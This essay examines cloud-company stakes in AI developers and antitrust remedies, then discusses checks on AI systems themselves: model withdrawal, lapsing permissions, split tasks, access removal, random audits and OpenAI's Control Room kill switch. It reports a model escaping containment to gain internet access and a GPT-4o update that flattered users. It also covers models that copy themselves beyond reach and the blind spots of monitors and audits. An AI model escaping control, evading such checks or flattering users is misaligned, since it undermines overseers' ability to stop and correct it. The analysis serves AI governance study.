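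The cloud companies expect to receive much more from Anthropic than they invest in it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, and Anthropic has promised to spend about six times as much with Amazon. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's and Nvidia's November 2025 investments alongside Anthropic's promise to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, a commitment that has since grown.

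Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its commitments to the three make up nearly a third of its $895 billion total. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds that Anthropic can end each contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

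Broadcom's loans show how a supplier can bind a customer to it without owning a stake. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can pay its chip rent with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

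A regulator would have trouble finding all of these links. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases.

### Why merger law missed these deals

Competition authorities in four jurisdictions have examined eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, found that nearly all fell outside merger law, usually because merger law tests for control. An investor that can influence a company's decisions but can't determine them may not have carried out a merger.

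Britain's Competition and Markets Authority came closest to a different answer. It found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI because it had invested billions, had informal access to OpenAI's leaders, was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's compute, and held an exclusive licence to its technology. But the authority decided that this influence fell short of control, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and could now get compute elsewhere.

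Other authorities mostly agreed. Germany decided it couldn't review the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as a merger, and Brazil cleared three deals on similar grounds. The exception was Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the models without buying the company. Brazil used a special power to order a review because the deal worked much like an acquisition. Britain had already reviewed and cleared it.

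Companies know what counts as control and can avoid it. Ten months after a restructuring that gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI, no authority had treated the stake as control. Vaithyanathan thinks a broader test could catch dependence between companies before it becomes permanent, but accepts that it would also catch ordinary investments. Officials would need new ways to tell the two apart.

A fixed threshold would be simpler, but it would have to measure the right kind of stake. The 1935 Act's threshold of 10% of the votes would miss Amazon and Google, whose Anthropic shares carry no votes, though the Act's vaguer test of a "controlling influence" might cover them.

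American merger law is already broader than the British test in that it covers the purchase of any part of a company if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had violated this law with a 23% stake in General Motors, which it had bought some forty years earlier. Du Pont supplied much of General Motors' paint and fabric, and the Court thought the shares had helped it win that business. A lower court then barred du Pont from voting the shares, but in 1961 the Supreme Court decided that this wasn't enough and ordered du Pont to give them up.

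A cloud company that owns shares in its customer is in a similar position, and du Pont's case suggests that a lack of voting rights would not be a complete defence. The government would still have to prove harm to competition. That would be difficult while Anthropic buys from several clouds and OpenAI has promised to spend about $300 billion with Oracle, more than it has promised Microsoft.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

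The FTC can demand private documents from companies without accusing them of anything. It used this power to produce the most detailed public account of these partnerships, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It shows that the cloud companies received much more than shares:

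- **Money that comes back.** The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. One cloud company noted that it risked little, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the developer failed.
- **A say in decisions.** Some agreements gave the cloud company consultation rights or advance notice of important decisions.
- **Control over releases.** At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it couldn't release a new model on its own first.
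- **Technology.** More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

In return, the developers got discounts on compute, some much larger than those that cloud companies advertise. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, limit other developers' access to compute, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor.

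The report did not decide whether any of this was illegal, so both sides have claimed support from it. Campaigners treat it as a guide for future lawsuits. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argues that it contains no disturbing findings. Ferguson (2025), joined by one other commissioner, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The contract terms are better evidence than the warnings, which describe what might happen. But the terms date from September 2024 or earlier, and the companies have since renegotiated some of them.

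### Selling the stakes

Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that competition authorities should unwind these shareholdings because they weaken competition and could spread one company's failure to the others. The cloud companies also count rises in the value of their stakes as profit, which added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If AI valuations fell sharply, the losses would reach pension savers through the large technology companies that dominate stock indexes.

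Separating the shares would reduce this risk only partly. If Anthropic failed, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still lose most of the $276 billion Anthropic has promised them, and would be left with data centres built to serve it.

A sale would also leave most of Microsoft's influence in place. The British authority identified three sources of influence, and only the investment takes the form of shares. Microsoft could sell all its shares and still keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Sharma himself cites evidence that influence doesn't depend on votes. Court documents show Microsoft's executives giving their views on who should join OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023, when Microsoft had no right to choose a director.

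For Anthropic, a sale could have the opposite of its intended effect. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the kind of share Amazon and Google hold generally becomes a voting share when an unrelated buyer acquires it. The buyers would therefore get votes that the sellers never had, though they still couldn't outvote the founders' special share.

Few buyers could afford the stakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the expected holdings after Anthropic's flotation. At the company's first-day valuation of about $2 trillion, the two stakes would be worth about $570 billion, seven times what the flotation raised. Sharma values Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at another $135 billion. The buyers most able to pay are other technology giants and the investment funds of oil-rich states, and selling to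 either would raise new worries about concentrated or foreign power.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could avoid the search for a buyer by giving the shares to their own shareholders, as du Pont eventually did. Millions of people and funds would then hold the shares directly. The companies would not have to sell any business or give a single buyer a discount. Spreading the distribution over several years would also prevent a sudden fall in the share price.

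Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would free the developers from some of their investors' influence. That would help if the worry is that a few cloud companies dominate the industry, but it wouldn't make the developers themselves less powerful. It might still make them easier to regulate. A government that wanted to limit a developer's compute would need the cloud companies to cooperate, and Amazon would have less reason to resist if it didn't own a seventh of the developer.

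### Separating cloud, chips and models

A broader proposal would stop companies from working at several stages of the AI industry at once. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several versions, including barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on) and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. It also suggests considering whether to make the technology giants sell their cloud businesses. Like Glass-Steagall, such a rule would apply to every company in the same position, so nobody would have to prove that a particular company had abused its position.

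The rule would affect the companies very differently:

- Google would have to choose between Google DeepMind and its cloud business.
- Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models as well as their stakes in other developers.
- Nvidia would have to sell its Anthropic shares but could keep selling chips.
- SpaceX might have to stop renting data centres to Anthropic or give up SpaceXAI.
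- Meta could keep its laboratory and its chips if it didn't rent chips to anyone else.

If the law defined a cloud company as any company that rents chips to outsiders, Google and SpaceX could comply by keeping all their chips for themselves. Anthropic would then lose two important suppliers, and the companies with their own chips would have a larger advantage. A legislature could prevent this by making Google and SpaceX honour their existing contracts, or by requiring them to separate their data centres from their laboratories even if they stopped renting out chips.

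An independent Google DeepMind would also need a compute supplier. At the end of 2025, DeepMind was using roughly a quarter of the five developers' combined compute. Only a few companies could supply that much, and Google would be the obvious choice. DeepMind would probably sign a long contract with its former owner, much as TikTok's new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm. Google could also secretly keep a copy of the model weights.

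A cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to favour one developer, cut off another or study its customers' plans. But it would still favour its largest customers and could dictate terms to developers with no other supplier. The 1935 Act dealt with this by regulating contracts as well as ownership. A similar law for AI could ban clauses that stop a developer from releasing a model first on its own service, and prevent cloud companies from using a customer's confidential information to build rival products. It could also let developers resell compute they have paid for but don't need.

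Contract rules would also have to cover sales channels. EconoTimes reports that about 44% of Anthropic's service revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. The marketplaces collect the money and pass it on after taking a fee, so a cloud company could pressure Anthropic even if it owned no shares and supplied no chips.

### How developers would pay for compute

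The best defence of these partnerships is that they paid for new competitors. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice what the company earned, so it needed outside money to continue (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). One company told the FTC's staff that few developers could keep advancing, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough compute. Without the partnerships, Google might have faced much weaker competition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

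The cloud companies had their own reasons to invest. Sharma quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, who feared that OpenAI might "ditch Azure for AWS", meaning leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. An investor can still fund a new competitor while protecting its own business, and Google has even funded a direct rival to its own laboratory. But Google may compete a little less hard with a company whose profits it shares.

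The defence is weaker for the leading developers than it used to be. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs had fallen to 55% of its revenue, and it can now raise money on the stock market. A forced sale wouldn't take back the money Amazon and Google have already invested, because the proceeds would go to them and Anthropic would keep its cash.

Future funding is a bigger problem. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion equal roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its revenue will probably grow, and it doesn't have to pay everything at once, but it relies on suppliers for part of the money. Broadcom's loans and $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets could cover up to $72 billion, or 8% of the total. If a new law blocked that money but left the commitments in place, Anthropic would have to raise the same amount elsewhere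 or cut its spending. If the law only banned suppliers from owning shares, they could offer more loans like Broadcom's, and Anthropic would have more debt and be just as dependent on them.

A complete ban would most hurt small developers that have no revenue and cannot raise money on the stock market. A legislature could instead let cloud companies invest in young developers but require the cloud companies to sell their shares within, say, five years of the developer passing a revenue threshold or going public. Investors would pay somewhat less for shares they had to sell later, so new developers would bear part of the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have already passed any likely threshold, so the law would have to give them time to replace the cloud companies' money before it took effect.

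## Applying the five checks to AI systems themselves

Breaking up OpenAI or forcing Amazon to sell its Anthropic shares would leave both developers' models running as before. As AI systems do more work without human help, more power depends on what people let those systems do, so a government or developer may want to limit a system directly. Each of the five checks has a version that applies to AI systems, and most of these versions are faster than the originals, but nearly all rely on the developer to carry them out.

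### How a system differs from a person or company

Ostracism removed one person from one place, but a model can run as thousands of copies in several data centres. An order against a model therefore has to specify whether it covers one running copy, every copy of the weights, or the weights combined with particular tools and permissions. Tools and permissions matter because the same model might be harmless when it answers questions and dangerous when it has a company's passwords. A model's successors may also share its faults. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers don't want, passed on their traits to models derived from them.

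AI systems also work much faster than institutions. Athens waited about two months between deciding to hold an ostracism and voting on whom to exile. In that time, one copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce about 500 million tokens, enough to fill nearly 4,000 books. Voters and courts can set rules for a system in advance, but they are too slow to stop it in the middle of a task.

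Punishment may not work either. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists sanctions that the law could apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Officials could disable an agent, remove it from a register, ban it from certain activities, confiscate its assets, or alter or destroy it. But developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, and people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than themselves. The threat of a sanction also may not deter an agent, because its motives may be quite unlike a person's. An ostracised Athenian stayed away partly because he had a family and a fortune to come back to. A check on an AI system can't rely on a similar motive, so it has to remove the system's ability to act.

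*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and shape what people read. It doesn't claim that the systems are conscious. One danger is that a company could blame its system for harm the company caused, and the article leaves open who should be liable. A check on a system is therefore safest if it supplements the company's own legal duties.

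### Withdrawing a model

The closest equivalent of exile is withdrawal from service. OpenAI tried this twice with GPT-4o, which many people used for company as well as work. It first replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, without warning. Users protested, some grieving for what they described as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026. This time it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could mean several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI removed the model on 13 February. At first, developers could still use it through the company's API.

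The 2025 reversal resembles Sam Altman's return to OpenAI four days after his dismissal. Both times, OpenAI gave in to people it needed to keep. But a model's popularity is little evidence of whether it is safe to keep. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and flattery can lead users to defend a model. Barnett expects growing dependence on AI, including AI companions, to make restrictions politically harder. The second withdrawal probably succeeded because users had notice and most had already moved to newer models. A regulator could require developers to keep a replacement ready for every widely used model.

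A withdrawal order can go to different lengths:

- The developer stops offering the model to the public. Anyone can check this by trying to use it.
- The developer also stops using the model itself. Inspectors would need access to its internal records.
- The developer deletes every copy. Nobody can yet verify this.

Barnett thinks even tamper-proof records of a training run wouldn't show whether a copy had escaped. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch any chips that could run it, and a small cluster might be enough to run it. A model that could copy itself to new machines and obtain computing time without human help might be impossible to withdraw. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he doubts even those would work.

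Deletion also makes a mistake permanent. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, so it can reverse a retirement, much as Athens could recall an exile. This works well for an outdated model, but a stored copy of a dangerous one could be stolen.

### Retirement dates and lapsing permissions

A developer could announce a model's retirement date on the day of its release. Customers would have time to prepare, and the model's admirers would find it harder to demand an exception. But a retired model's work usually passes to a more capable successor. A bank that replaced its old model on schedule would give AI at least as much power as before.

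Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose sunset clauses on AI systems' authority to make decisions, so that the authority ends unless somebody renews it. They worry especially about systems that governments introduce in a crisis and then keep, such as contact-tracing apps or expanded predictive policing. In their view, an AI system's authority is always borrowed from the people who rely on it. After a failure, a minister can try to restore trust by holding a public hearing and promising reform, but an AI system needs people to do this for it.

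Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide small claims for one year. After that, human staff take over again unless the legislature renews the permission. By then the agency may have few people left who know how to do the work, which would leave the legislature little choice but to renew.

Two British cases that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss suggest that a government can withdraw an automated system more easily when it has a fallback. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, the government graded pupils with an algorithm that marked down those from disadvantaged schools. Ministers were able to abandon it within days because teachers had already submitted their own assessments. By contrast, when an automated system at the welfare department flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud, the department paused only parts of it.

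The agency in the example could keep a fallback by having staff decide a random tenth of the claims throughout the year. This would cost money, but staff would keep their skills, and the legislature could compare the staff's record with the system's before voting on renewal.

Expiry dates won't stop every expansion of an AI system's authority. Rost describes three ways a capable system's role could grow: legislators might give it more tasks because it did earlier ones well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, or the boundaries of its task might prove vague. An expiry date helps most with crisis powers, because somebody has to defend them once the crisis is over. It helps least when the system performs well, because each renewal will look sensible even if together they give it more authority than anyone would have granted at once.

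### Dividing work among several systems

The equivalent of a breakup is to divide a task so that no single system controls all of it. One system could prepare a payment, another could check it, and a third could have the authority to send it. Rost suggests that having systems check one another could reduce the danger of relying on a single one.

Adding a second AI checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker misses 10% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of the faults that the first one misses, 6% get through. Kolt expects developers to use a handful of base models for agents that draft and interpret laws, so agents that look different may share flaws.

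A second AI system adds protection only if it has different flaws from the first and a clear duty to object. Without that duty, each system might leave a problem for the others to raise, as committee members sometimes do. For irreversible decisions, a named person would be a better final checker, if they have time to review the decision properly.

### Taking away access and money

Divestiture is much easier for an AI system than for a company because the system legally owns nothing. Its accounts, budget and computing time belong to its developer or its users, who can take them away without finding a buyer or going to court.

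OpenAI has already done this with network access. After a series of incidents, it decided to stop letting frontier models use the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The restriction reduces the harm a model can do, whatever causes it to misbehave.

But many customers buy an AI agent so that it can use the internet, read their email and pay their bills. Each customer who grants such access gives the system some of the power that the developer withheld in training, and no single organisation keeps a list of these grants. Access to money needs particular care because, as Kolt points out, agents can already hire people online to act for them. A spending limit has to apply to all copies of a system together, because 1,000 copies that may each spend $1,000 can spend $1 million in total.

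Boddy and Joseph propose limiting an AI system's agency, which they divide into how rigid its preferences are, how much it does without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could set different limits for different industries and a maximum for all systems. A very capable model could then remain useful while acting less on its own initiative.

Boddy and Joseph propose that developers measure and adjust agency inside the model. Researchers have used similar methods to change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age or education, but Boddy and Joseph offer no experiments on agency and accept that their approach needs testing. Cancelling a password is cruder, but an inspector can easily confirm that the password no longer works.

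### Drawing audits and reviewers by lot

Athens drew jurors on the morning of a trial so that litigants couldn't prepare for them. A developer or regulator could also use a lottery to choose which of a system's tasks people will audit, and who will do it. If auditors check a fraction *q* of the tasks, and the system does something wrong in *k* of them, the chance that they see at least one wrongful act is

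1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Wrongful acts | Auditors check 1% of tasks | Auditors check 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Random audits are good at detecting repeated wrongdoing but bad at preventing a single disaster. The figures in the table also hold only if auditors recognise every wrongful act they examine. If they recognise only one in five, the chance that a 1% audit catches at least one of 100 wrongful acts falls from 63% to 18%.

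Choosing reviewers by lot works best with a large pool, and the pool for frontier AI is small. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If a regulator drew one of the four for each assessment, a developer would have a one-in-four chance of guessing which. Athens, by comparison, drew its jurors from a pool of about 6,000. Drawing individual reviewers from all four organisations would make the result harder to predict.

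### Whether overseers have to understand what they oversee

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can accept the reasons for a law only if they can follow them, contest an official's decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and rely on an expert's record only if they can assess it.

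Existing institutions can cope with large gaps in knowledge. A central bank knows more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation met its target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint someone else. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still judge its results and replace the governor.

Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, and assumes it at least tries to do its job. He asks whether its authority would be legitimate, accountable, correctable, open to challenge, limited in scope, and safe if it failed. Overseers who couldn't follow its reasoning couldn't judge its justifications, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions, so checks that used to fail separately would fail together. He thinks better institutions could help limit the system's scope and contain its failures, but that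 the problems of legitimacy and of challenging a permanently superior system would need new political theory.

The argument depends on a distinction between hidden reasoning and reasoning that nobody could follow. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help with a system whose reasoning people couldn't follow even when they could see all of it. Rost acknowledges that much of his pessimism about legitimacy would disappear if researchers learned to translate such reasoning into terms people can follow.

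A critic might object that Rost's tests come from theories that value public understanding, so a system that nobody understands is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair answer for the tests as a whole, but some checks on power have never required much understanding. Athenians could exile Themistocles without understanding his plans, as long as they were able to make him leave.

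The table separates what overseers need to know to carry out each check from what they need to know to use it well.

| Check | To carry it out | To use it well |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Where the copies are | Whether the danger justifies the cost |
| Letting a permission lapse | Nothing, if it ends by default | Whether the system deserves renewal |
| Dividing the work | How to separate the tasks | Whether the systems share flaws |
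| Removing access or money | Which accounts and connections the system has | Which of them are dangerous |
| Auditing by lot | Nothing, for the draw itself | Whether the work is sound |

Withdrawal, lapsing permissions and the removal of access require only that people can switch something off or refuse it. Splitting and random audits lose much of their value if people can't judge the work. Other AI systems could help the auditors, but the auditors would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

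An off switch also doesn't resolve Rost's question about legitimacy. When a system refuses someone benefits, that person needs a reason and a way to appeal, and an official's power to turn the system off provides neither.

### How OpenAI stops a model

OpenAI rebuilt its kill switch in 2026 after an earlier one failed. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, also describes an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

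OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause in two months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that security upgrades after an earlier incident had proved insufficient.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system of the same name that tracks the jobs models run across the company's research computers, including training, testing and data processing. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model, and that Control Room stops the job by making the computers deny that permission. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from permissions that the computers have briefly stored.

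Control Room refuses by default, so if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it works again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a similar rule for security alerts, under which the job stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the model running. Nobody has to work out what the model was doing or why, so the rules are more like an expiring permit than a trial. The 30 minutes may matter more than the 35 seconds, because at 100 tokens a second, one copy can write 180,000 tokens in half an hour and 3,500 in 35 seconds. The monitoring system can pause a job directly for more serious risks, according to 凤凰网.

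Control Room is a limited check on OpenAI's systems. It covers all frontier research jobs but not the company's public services, where OpenAI says it already has ways to take models offline. It can't stop a stolen copy running on somebody else's computers. OpenAI also decides when to use it, so a government that wanted a halt would need the company's cooperation. The evidence that it works comes from OpenAI, which presumably also considered its previous kill switch adequate.

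Restarting a model is harder than stopping it, because somebody has to decide that the model is safe. Three days before the September pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. The company has since added reviews at later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

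If an outside body judged these documents, the arrangement would be close to a licence that expires. But OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

Rost's argument is most persuasive here. People who can't understand a system can keep it switched off, but they have no good basis for switching it on again. They would have to choose between giving up its benefits and trusting it, and they might not be able to leave it off for long if hospitals already depended on it. One of his suggestions is to confine such a system to work that people can judge by its results. Overseers could apply this to a restart by beginning with tasks such as computer-checked proofs, where a wrong answer is easy to detect.
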